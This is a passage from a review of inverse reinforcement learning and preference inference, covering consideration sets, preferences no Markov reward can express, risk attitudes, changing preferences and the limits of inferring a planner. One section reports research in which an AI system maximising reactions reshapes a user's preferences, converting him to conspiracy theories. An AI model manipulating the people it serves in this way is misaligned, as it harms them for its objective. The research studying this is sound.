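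Jonnavittula and Losey prove that assuming too large a set of options makes the observer overconfident, whereas larger sets tended to make Freedman and colleagues' observer underconfident. The proof depends on the agent being perfectly rational, and with a noisy agent an extra option can weaken the evidence. If the peanut observer wrongly added a second flashy packet to a set containing the two packets and buying nothing, a packaging-lover would be less likely to pick the packet the shopper bought, and the observer's confidence would fall from 88 per cent to 82.

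Watching the agent for longer reveals her choice set only slowly, because she avoids her worst options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if an agent can either tilt a cup or turn it over, and β is 5, the chance that she turns it over at least once in 50 attempts is at most 29 per cent.

They instead generate alternatives from what she did by adding small errors to her movements, using fewer joystick commands, or holding the commands steadier. Ten students tested the method on three tasks that the researchers had made too hard to demonstrate properly. In one, moving the arm also tilted the cup. The method recovered the intended reward function more accurately than standard IRL did, and the students preferred the resulting behaviour. But the method treats each demonstration as the limit of what the person can do, so it could infer that someone who tilts a cup to pour from it is trying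 to hold it level.

### Overlooked or disliked

Economists and marketing researchers call the options a person considers her consideration set. Without some assumption about that set, her choices reveal nothing about her preferences. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (Cheung, Lin and Sheu, 2026) gives a one-line proof. If a shopper notices exactly one product on each trip, and notices each product as often as she buys it, her purchases are consistent with any preferences.

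Even a weak assumption about which options a person considered can help in inferring her preferences. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) assumes only that each person considers at least a certain number of options, and allows what she considers to depend on her preferences in any way. For example, if she overlooks at most one of ten products, whatever she buys must be her favourite or second favourite.

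Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, measured the error in an experiment where they knew the choice sets. They asked 149 students to make 50 choices each from random selections of ten products, with expensive products more likely to appear. A standard model, fitted as if the students had seen all ten products each time, estimated the effect of price on their choices at −0.054. With the real selections, the estimate was −0.173. The standard model underestimated the effect of price because the students often bought expensive products when cheaper ones weren't available. It also treated products that rarely appeared as unpopular.

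Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then estimated attention and preferences together, using only the choices and prices. In a standard model where people consider every option, a £1 rise in the price of A affects sales of B exactly as much as a £1 rise in the price of B affects sales of A. This symmetry can fail if prices also affect what people notice. For example, a customer may look around when her own insurer raises its price but never hear about a rival's price cut. They used such asymmetries to estimate a price effect of −0.157 or −0.196, depending on the estimation method. Both are far closer to the truth than −0.054.

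They applied the method to Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme, where over 90 per cent of returning customers keep their plan. If these customers stay to avoid the trouble of a new plan, moving them to a cheaper one could leave them worse off. In the model that allowed for inattention, moving everyone had almost no benefit on average, but moving only those who would save at least $300 had large benefits.

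However, neither asymmetry nor symmetry is conclusive evidence of whether people considered every product. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) show in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* that asymmetry can arise even when people consider everything, if an extra pound is worth more to them with one product than with another. Symmetry can hold even when people overlook some products, if they overlook the same ones whatever the prices.

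Bhattacharya and Martin also prove that if prices don't affect what people notice, an observer can always treat a product someone overlooked as one she noticed but ranks below everything she considers, and her predicted choices will be the same at every combination of prices and incomes. An economist can therefore calculate the effect of a tax on the cheap peanuts without knowing whether a shopper has never seen them or would never buy them, since the tax costs her nothing either way. But an assistant that points out the cheap packet helps only a shopper who had overlooked it.

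A subsidy could distinguish shoppers who overlooked the cheap packet from those who noticed it but chose not to buy it. If the subsidy were large enough that everyone who noticed the packet would take it, anyone who still left it on the shelf must have overlooked it.

AI agents also fail to consider some options. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI assistants bought from AI-run businesses. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, accepted the first proposal 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third. In some settings GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never waited for a second proposal. An observer who compared the accepted proposal with all the later ones would wrongly conclude that the model had picked the better deal, when the model had simply taken the first to arrive.

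The order of a list can also affect what an agent chooses. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found that GPT-4o chose the first of two listed products in 56 per cent of trials, and in about 65 per cent when little else separated them. They warn that inferring preferences from such choices risks "reporting position as preference". Varying the order doesn't fully solve this, because an agent that always picks the first product will then choose each one half the time and appear indifferent.

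### What counts as an action

Before an observer can list the agent's options, it has to decide which of her movements are choices. IRL algorithms usually receive behaviour that someone has already divided into states and actions. This division is easy for a car, where a computer can record the steering and braking, but harder for a video of two pilots, in which a slight nudge of the controls or a nod to the other pilot may be an important action.

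Suppose someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. An observer who thinks the pilot could have held still will infer that he preferred to hit the attacker. But if he had no control over the reflex, his choice set contained only the blow. The blow then has probability 1 under every reward function, so the observer can't learn anything from it about what he wants.

Philosophers and neuroscientists might try to settle the question by studying what happens in the brain before such a blow, which the video doesn't show. An observer who uses a ready-made program to label the actions accepts whatever answer is built into its labels.

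## Preferences that no Markov reward function can express

A more accurate discount factor, transition function or choice set would correct most of the errors described so far. But some people have preferences that no reward function in the observer's model can represent, however much the observer knows about their beliefs, options and patience. A Markov reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so it can't represent a preference that depends on anything else.

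### Soup one day, salad the next

Suppose a canteen serves soup and salad, and one customer always wants whichever she didn't have the day before. The observer models her choice as one state with two actions. She has soup on half the days, so under any of the three standard models the observer infers that she likes the two equally. An assistant that relied on this inference might order soup every day, and she would be disappointed every day after the first.

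No other reward function would help, because with one state the observer can only assign one number to soup and one to salad. If the numbers differ, the agent should favour the same lunch every day.

The order of her lunches would reveal the problem, because someone indifferent between soup and salad would alternate perfectly for ten days with a probability of only 1 in 512. But a standard algorithm multiplies the probabilities of the actions taken in each state, so its result depends only on how often she took each action. Its result is the same for ten alternating lunches as for five soups followed by five salads.

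Adding yesterday's lunch to the state solves the problem, because there are then two states and a reward of 1 for changing lunches describes her perfectly. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of lunches remembered. Ten remembered lunches make 1,024 possible histories, and a year of daily lunches can cover at most 355 of them. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, remembering five steps takes about 24 million histories. A summary such as the number of days since her last soup needs far fewer states, but the observer has to know which summary matters to her.

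### One coffee a day

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward function can express certain tasks. In one version of the problem, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function expresses it if all the acceptable policies are optimal and all the others are worse. One task that no Markov reward function can express is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the agent's position. Another is to take a different action in each of two states.

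For an everyday version of the second task, suppose a commuter passes a coffee kiosk at the station and then a coffee machine at the office. She wants exactly one coffee and doesn't mind where she gets it. Let a coffee be worth x at the station and y at the office, after discounting. Two coffees are then worth x + y, and none is worth 0. Since she doesn't mind where she gets her one coffee, x must equal y. If both are positive, two coffees are better than one. If both are negative, none is better than one. If both are 0, she doesn't care how many she has.

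If she buys her coffee at the station on half of all days and at the office on the rest, a standard observer infers that x and y are both 0. Those values imply that she buys two coffees on a quarter of days and none on another quarter. She never does either, so an observer who checked whole days would notice the error.

If she always buys her coffee at the station, the observer sees nothing wrong and infers that she likes coffee at the station and dislikes it at the office. When the station kiosk closes, an assistant using the inferred reward function lets her go without coffee.

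Any deterministic policy without memory is easy to fit perfectly with a Markov reward function. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that such a policy is optimal if the reward is +1 for the action it takes in each state and −1 for any other.

Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their goals at random, so this is weak evidence of how often their goals lack a suitable reward function. Abel and colleagues also assume deterministic policies and a finite environment.

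One of their theorems shows that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. This matters especially to an observer who wants to predict behaviour in other environments.

### Limits on risk and open options

Skalse and Abate (2024) set a stricter standard in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, requiring a reward function to rank all policies as the agent does. They argue that the ranking of the other policies matters too, because the best policy is often impossible to find in practice.

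"On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive ..." proves that if someone has several aims, each with its own reward function, a single Markov reward function can represent her overall ranking only if some weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. Except in special cases, it therefore can't represent strict priorities among aims, concern for whichever aim is doing worst, or a threshold that one aim must reach before another counts. One such special case is a threshold that every policy reaches.

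Suppose a commuter enjoys cycling (worth 10) more than taking the bus (worth 5), but cycling makes her late 20 per cent of the time and the bus never does. She will accept at most a 10 per cent chance of being late. Her best policy is to toss a coin each morning to choose between them, which makes her late 10 per cent of the time and is worth 7.5 on average. Any reward function values the coin toss halfway between always cycling and always taking the bus, so it can't rank the coin toss above both.

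A standard observer again sees a 50/50 split and infers indifference. This time the order of her choices doesn't reveal the error, because her coin tosses are independent. The observer would have to watch her in another environment. If cycling made her late 40 per cent of the time, she would cycle on a quarter of mornings. An observer who knew the values of 10 and 5, and assumed she was optimal, would have inferred from the original split that being late reduces her reward by 25, and so would expect her never to cycle in the new environment.

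Other preferences concern what the agent could do, whether or not she does it. Skalse and Abate call these modal and give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. If the environment is known, a reward function can express this instruction by penalising every state from which the agent cannot return. But no single reward function can express a modal preference for all transition functions, unless the modal part of the preference makes no difference.

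For example, a tourist may avoid a village because it has no late train home. An observer who doesn't know her reason infers that she dislikes the village, which fits her behaviour perfectly. If a night bus starts running, she will be happy to go, but an assistant using the inferred reward function will still keep her away.

### When a richer state helps

The usual reply to such examples is that the observer chose too small a state. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show when this reply works. They consider preferences between probability distributions over histories, and prove that a Markov reward function can represent them exactly when five axioms hold:

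- Completeness: she prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1.

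The factor in the last axiom acts as a discount factor, except that it may differ from step to step.

The first four axioms are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic conditions for maximising expected utility. They guarantee a utility for each history, and the reward for a step can then be defined as the amount by which the step raises that utility. This reward may depend on everything that has happened before, unless the fifth axiom also holds.

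The canteen customer's preferences violate only the fifth axiom. Having soup today reverses her preference between soup and salad tomorrow, and multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot reverse a preference. Adding the previous day's lunch to the state repairs this, just as recording whether the commuter at the station has already had a coffee helps in that case.

The commuter who tosses a coin breaks independence. She prefers the bus to cycling, so by that axiom she should prefer a certain bus ride to a coin toss between the two. No amount of memory repairs this, because no utility function over histories can represent her ranking. (If she instead counted her late arrivals and cycled only when she had some to spare, the count could go into the state.)

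*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to completeness because some values may not be comparable. Someone who can't compare a career in nursing with one in music might choose either, and an observer would take this for indifference. A small pay rise for nurses could distinguish the two, because it would lead an indifferent person to choose nursing but might make no difference to someone who couldn't compare the careers.

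Psychologists have found that people often violate the classic axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from her behaviour, so she may have a goal that satisfies the axioms and pursue it badly. This defends the theory, but an observer who sees only her behaviour still can't tell whether an inconsistency comes from her goal or from a mistake.

Putting the whole history into the state also makes the inferred reward function less informative. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses full histories so that the same plan can have a different value after a traumatic past than after a happy one. But if no history occurs twice, a reward of 1 for whatever the agent did after each history fits any record. An observer can therefore explain everything the agent did without learning anything about what it will do next.

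### Work and play

A person can also need memory to balance two aims that are each Markov. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of someone who chooses every day between work and play. A day of play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, while a day of work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. She values a plan by adding the two discounted totals.

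| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

She decides to play today and start work tomorrow. If she makes the same calculation the next day, she plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Hyperbolic discounting produces similar preference reversals, but here each aim has an ordinary exponential discount factor.

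Pitis proves that no Markov reward function can combine aims with arbitrary discount factors if the agent's overall preferences must meet three conditions. They must satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the agent's preferences today about tomorrow must agree with the ones it will have tomorrow, and the agent must be indifferent between two plans whenever they are equally good by each of its aims. If the discount factors are equal, a weighted sum of the rewards works.

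The repair in this case requires the agent to remember only one extra number for each aim. Every day, she multiplies each aim's weight by that aim's discount factor. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so she works.

An observer who models her choice with a single state misreads her with or without this memory. Without it, she plays every day, and the observer infers that she prefers a life of play to a life of work, although she ranks a life of play last. Her behavior is so regular that the observer has no reason to suspect the error. With the memory, she plays on the first day and works on all the others, so the observer takes the first day for a random slip. The observer could learn that it was part of the plan only by comparing many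 such people, all of whom played on their first day.

### Gambling with a full wallet

A person's attitude to risk can also depend on what they have already gained. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a choice between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people who have earned nothing so far to take the €50, but most people who already have €1,000 to gamble.

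Suppose the safe option pays €50, the gamble pays €150 half the time and nothing otherwise, and the person values her final total at its square root. With nothing in her wallet, the safe option is worth √50 ≈ 7.1 to her and the gamble √150 / 2 ≈ 6.1. With €1,000, the safe option is worth about 32.4 and the gamble about 32.8. If she arrives with €1,000 half the time and nothing the other half, an observer using a standard model whose state leaves out her earnings sees a 50/50 split and infers that she values the two options equally. Sorting her choices by what she had earned would show that she gambles when she has €1,000 and plays safe when she has nothing.

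Changing the rewards doesn't generally reproduce such an attitude. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov reward functions rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one function's totals must equal the other's multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. So no reward function can have totals equal to the square root or logarithm of another's. Exceptions exist if only the sequences possible in a particular environment count, but Skalse and Abate point out that a reward function built for one environment would not lead to the same behaviour in another.

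Lazzati and Metelli instead assume that the agent maximises

E[U(total reward)],

where U is an increasing utility function. A straight line gives the standard model, and a curve that flattens out, like the square root, describes someone who avoids risk. To find the best policy for a given U, they add the reward earned so far to the state. An observer who uses standard IRL can't simply do the same, because the rewards are what it is trying to infer. It would have to add the whole history.

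The researchers asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step problem with money as the reward. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned. This is direct evidence against a Markov policy, though the sample was small and the participants only described their choices.

The method infers the utility function U and takes the reward function as known. Even then, many utility functions usually fit behaviour in one environment, and they can predict different choices in another. If the environment is deterministic, U has no effect on behaviour, so the observer learns nothing about U. Lazzati and Metelli prove that knowing all the agent's optimal deterministic policies, for every possible transition function and reward function, would determine U completely. No real observer could collect that much data, but observing the agent in a few well-chosen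 environments can rule out many candidates.

### Cautious drivers

A utility function can't explain every attitude to risk. In the Ellsberg paradox, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins, and also when black wins. An observer who assumes that people maximize expected utility has to conclude from the first choice that they think the second urn has fewer red balls than black, and from the second choice that they think it has more. These conclusions contradict each other, so in this case the observer can tell that the model is wrong.

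Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) allow for such choices in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, which extends a method that Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues published in 2017. The agent has a set of probability distributions in mind and judges each plan by its average cost under the worst of them. She is neutral about risk if the set contains only the true distribution, and considers only the worst case if it contains every distribution. The observer infers both the set and the costs.

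Ten people tested the method in a driving simulator, where they had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. The researchers fitted their model to one minute of driving and used it to predict another minute. The model's error in predicting the distance between the cars was 3 to 22 per cent lower than that of standard IRL, with the largest gains for cautious drivers.

The two methods could also infer different costs. For one driver who often braked early, the new method put a weight of 0.64 on falling too far behind and 0.07 on getting too close, while standard IRL put 0.23 on falling behind and 0.19 on getting too close. Standard IRL wrongly attributed part of her caution about what the other car might do to a lack of interest in keeping up with it.

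But apparent caution may be a false belief. The most cautious driver stayed about six car lengths behind and drove as if the other car had between a 50 and 85 per cent chance of braking, when the real chance was 30 per cent. The participants were never told the probabilities, so she may have feared a collision more than others did or misjudged how often the car braked. Singh and colleagues' method represents both explanations by the same set of distributions.

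### Preferences that change

All these methods assume that the agent's preferences stay the same while the observer watches. Suppose a man chooses news over conspiracy videos on 73 per cent of days for three months, then chooses the videos on 73 per cent of days for the next three. An observer who fits one reward function to the whole record infers that he is indifferent, although he had a preference in each period.

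Comparing the two periods would show that his behaviour had changed, but his preferences may have stayed the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers agents who are still learning. Such an agent may act differently over time while wanting the same thing.

The observer may also have caused the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that influence the people they serve. The paper extends the MDP with a cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how a person evaluates events, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. The system's actions can change this state, and with it the person's reward function.

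In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. He hates them at first, so the first exposure has a reward of −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later exposure has a reward of 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they occur will convert him if it has more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have much the same objective.

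Using only Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward function, the system will keep him one. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences on the first day might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would later have questioned.

An observer can add Bob's cognitive state to the MDP's state, which makes his reactions Markov again and may make them easier to predict. But the observer still has to decide whether to judge the system's actions by Bob's earlier preferences or his later ones. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that it forbids the system to act in many situations.

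Better data, such as a comparison of Bob with similar people who never saw the videos, could show how far the system caused the change, but not whether the change was good for him. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same rewards can fit a case where the influence seems desirable. For example, a student who hates his first piano lessons and later loves to play could have exactly Bob's rewards.

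## Learning the decision model and the preferences together

Most of the corrections described so far replace one assumption about how the agent decides with a better one, which someone still has to choose. The natural remedy is to infer both how she decides and what she prefers from her behaviour. Some of the methods above already do this on a small scale, by inferring a discount rate or a planning depth. But a researcher first has to write down the possible ways of deciding.

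Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if the observer allows for every possible way the agent might make decisions, the agent's behaviour reveals nothing about what she wants.

### Any behaviour fits any preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann call the agent's way of deciding a planner. A planner p turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π, and it contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer doesn't know the planner or the reward function but has every other advantage, including complete knowledge of the environment and the agent's policy. The observer's only task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

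For any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. One example is the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The policy alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

The example of the woman who bought a gym membership and then went home can be reduced to two decisions with no randomness. At the desk she can buy or leave, and at the gym door she can exercise or go home. All four pairs below produce her actual behavior, which is to buy and then go home.

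| Planner | Buy | Leave | Exercise | Go home | What an assistant would do with these rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Have her buy and go home |
| Indifferent: buys and goes home whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Stop her from buying |
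| Tempted: plans to exercise but gives in at the door | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Have her buy and exercise |

A friend would probably choose the tempted pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three degenerate, and an observer can construct them for any policy. In a talk, Armstrong described the rational pair as the theory that every decision people make is the best one they could have made.

An assistant that can't choose between reward functions can at best halve its worst-case loss. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the wrong choice at the gym door can mean a loss of 2 for the woman. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no strategy guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) that whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

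Watching her in more environments doesn't help. It would if she were known to be optimal, but an unknown planner may do something different in each environment, and an indifferent planner can copy all of it. The same gap appears when the observer works with probabilities:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. The observer can't calculate how likely her behaviour is under given preferences without first deciding how likely each planner is.

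### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. A planner that just copies a policy looks like the kind of theory that this preference, known as Occam's razor, should eliminate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing (its Kolmogorov complexity), and their argument has five steps:

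1. Any pair that fits the policy can generate it, by applying the planner to the reward function. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any such pair.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a program for a degenerate pair. The rational pair, for instance, needs only a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
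3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is a good deal longer than the simplest pair.
5. An observer who prefers short programs will therefore pass over the reasonable pair.

They prove the first three steps for any programming language in which the basic operations are short, and they prove that negating both halves of a pair gives another pair of about the same length. In the negated pair, the tempted woman hates exercise but plans as if she loved it. A program that minimizes reward is about as long as one that maximizes it, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

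Step 4 is a conjecture, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer three arguments for it. First, a reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, a reasonable pair has to settle questions on which people disagree. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people who hear an argument about which choice between gambles is rational sometimes change their minds. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple formula without finding one.

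These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but the policy is complicated too, since a human brain produces it. Step 4 requires the reasonable pair to be longer than the shortest program for the policy. If people worked by applying a planner to a reward function, the shortest program for their behaviour might do the same, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the reasonable pair because they would have to contain that program. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a theory's probability, so a pair only 10 bits longer is about 1,000 times less likely. Physicists could similarly replace the laws of nature with a single law that everything happens exactly as it did, but few people distrust simplicity in physics for that reason.

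Step 4 is more plausible if people don't work that way. *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (Christiano, 2015) describes human decisions as the product of a messy collection of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If no part of the brain corresponds to a reward function, the shortest program for a person's behaviour won't contain one. Dividing the program into aims and mistakes would then take extra information, as step 4 requires.

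The result also depends on how one measures simplicity. Someone could design a programming language in which a single symbol stands for the true pair, but only by knowing the true pair already. Armstrong and Mindermann consider several less artificial changes:

- Penalising slow programs seems to count against the rational planner, which has to run the policy once for every action it compares. But the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself.
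- Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the indifferent pair, whose rewards are all zero. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the rational and anti-rational pairs.
- Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three. It still allows mixtures, such as a woman who is indifferent at the desk and rational at the gym door.

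### How people read each other's aims

People seem to solve this problem every day. A friend who hears about the unused membership doesn't seriously consider that the woman is anti-rational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built their planning model to imitate how people recognise someone's goal even when that person fails to reach it.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people as well. If people agree about each other's aims, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. These normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One example is that few people want to waste money. The name recalls David Hume's claim that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without a further premise.

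Agreement shows that people share these assumptions, but not that the assumptions are right. We have some independent reason to trust the assumptions, since people have similar brains and each person has first-hand experience of their own thinking. The assumptions are least reliable where people disagree about what is rational, as they do about the gambles.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help, because the theorem covers only behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob is playing as if he has them. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the odds, that he doesn't have the cards. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and think, based on his confidence, that he does. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

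If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. The observer would have to know what the variables in the code stand for, which is much harder to establish for signals in a brain. It would be easier to watch Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, although the observer would again have to assume that she tries to get what she wants.

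### Why better prediction is not enough

Christiano considers an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem, since no real observer has such resources, but regards even this version as wide open.

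An assistant meant to do better than the person it learns from must know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, so any improvement it makes depends on its model of those mistakes. Even a model that predicts her behaviour perfectly only reproduces it, mistakes included, so making predictions more accurate, as engineers normally do to improve a model, does not show which parts are mistakes.

A model with the wrong preferences can even predict behaviour more accurately than one with the right preferences. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning*, describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of her days correctly, and may do better than one who understands her goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it.

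Christiano accepts that the usual methods work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. More knowledge of the brain might not help, because the best scientific account may be that the brain optimises reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's wishes.

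### Teaching a neural network how an agent plans

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner with as few assumptions as possible. They assumed that the agent plans the same way in similar environments. An anti-rational agent with negated rewards can be just as consistent, so each of their two algorithms needs a second assumption.

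Both algorithms use a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. An observer who knows the rewards can learn the planner by adjusting the network until it reproduces the agent's behaviour. If the observer knows the planner instead, they can hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

- Algorithm 1 assumes that the observer knows the agent's rewards in some tasks. It trained the network on 7,000 such policies, then held it fixed and inferred the rewards behind another 1,000.
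- Algorithm 2 assumes that the agent is close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent and used it to make a first guess at the rewards. It then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 observed policies.

The simulated agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six kinds of agent: optimal agents, naive hyperbolic discounters, sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners, and agents who were either overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind also had a version that made Boltzmann-random errors. An assistant then planned with the inferred rewards, and its score was the share of the highest possible reward that it earned. The table shows this score averaged over the six kinds of agent.

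| Observer's method | Agents without slips | Agents with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 87% | 92% |
| Algorithm 2 (agent close to optimal) | 87% | 86% |
| Algorithm 2 without the optimal starting point | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation that assumes optimality | 96% | 48% |

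Learning the planner was the safer choice because both algorithms roughly matched or beat the better of the two fixed assumptions. But for agents without slips, an exact calculation that assumed the agent was optimal beat every network, even though that assumption was wrong for five of the six kinds of agent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning a bias is much smaller than the loss from using a neural network as the planner.

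The results support that conclusion only for agents without slips. For agents that slip, the exact calculation did far worse than learning, and a fair test would need an exact calculation that allows for slips. The task was also forgiving, because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals that square's location even if its route is biased, and an assistant needs to know little else.

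The version without the optimal starting point illustrates the impossibility result in practice. It predicted 72 per cent of the optimal agent's moves on new grids, more than any other method, but its inferred rewards earned only 3 per cent, the same for all twelve agents. This suggests that the network had learned to predict the behaviour almost without using the rewards, much as an indifferent planner does. For the optimal agent, the exact calculation inferred rewards that earned 98 per cent, although it predicted only 26 per cent of the moves, partly because several moves were often equally good.

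Later work has removed much of the practical difficulty. *Supervised Reward Inference* trains a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. On the same test, with 5,000 examples, it did at least as well as Algorithm 1 for every kind of agent and came close to the maximum. It also learned where a robot arm should put an object from gestures that only reached towards the goal. Robots trained on the inferred rewards brought the object 82 per cent of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for robots trained on the true rewards.

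The method still depends on tasks with known rewards. Skalse and Abate expect learned models of behaviour to be more accurate than simple ones but never completely right.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Tasks with known goals can rule out the degenerate pairs. If someone offers the woman £100 to exercise and she does, she is not indifferent to rewards. If she wants the money, she isn't anti-rational either. That she wants it is a normative assumption, though few people would dispute it. Reddy and colleagues used the same kind of evidence when they inferred players' beliefs about a video game from landings with known targets.

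It is harder to justify applying what the observer learned from the paid visit to an unpaid one, because the money may make the agent plan more carefully than usual. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may have different biases in different kinds of task.

Observing someone in several environments helps if the observer knows how they differ and the planner stays the same. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study an observer who sees a person's choices but not the results. Suppose a diner recognises every good meal but persuades himself that half of the bad ones were good too. A restaurant that is good on 60 per cent of visits then seems good on

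0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 80 per cent

of them. His choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased diner whose restaurant really is good 80 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on choices alone can tell the two apart better than guessing.

An experiment can separate them if the bias depends on what the diner already believes. A diner with confirmation bias dismisses more bad meals the more he likes the restaurant. If the restaurant serves only bad meals for long enough, an unbiased diner will stop going, but a biased one will probably keep coming back. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test works if the biased diner starts out confident enough. But the observer has to know in advance what form the bias might take. The test can also fail when the bias is fixed, as with a diner who overlooks some good meals but recognises every bad one.

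The woman could also say that she wants to exercise. Speaking is a kind of behaviour, so Christiano's table would already contain her answer, and her words help only if the observer assumes that they reflect what she wants. That assumption is usually reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method that attaches ordinary-language labels to the dimensions of an inferred preference model, so that people can read and correct them in words. This improved preference learning in two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449.

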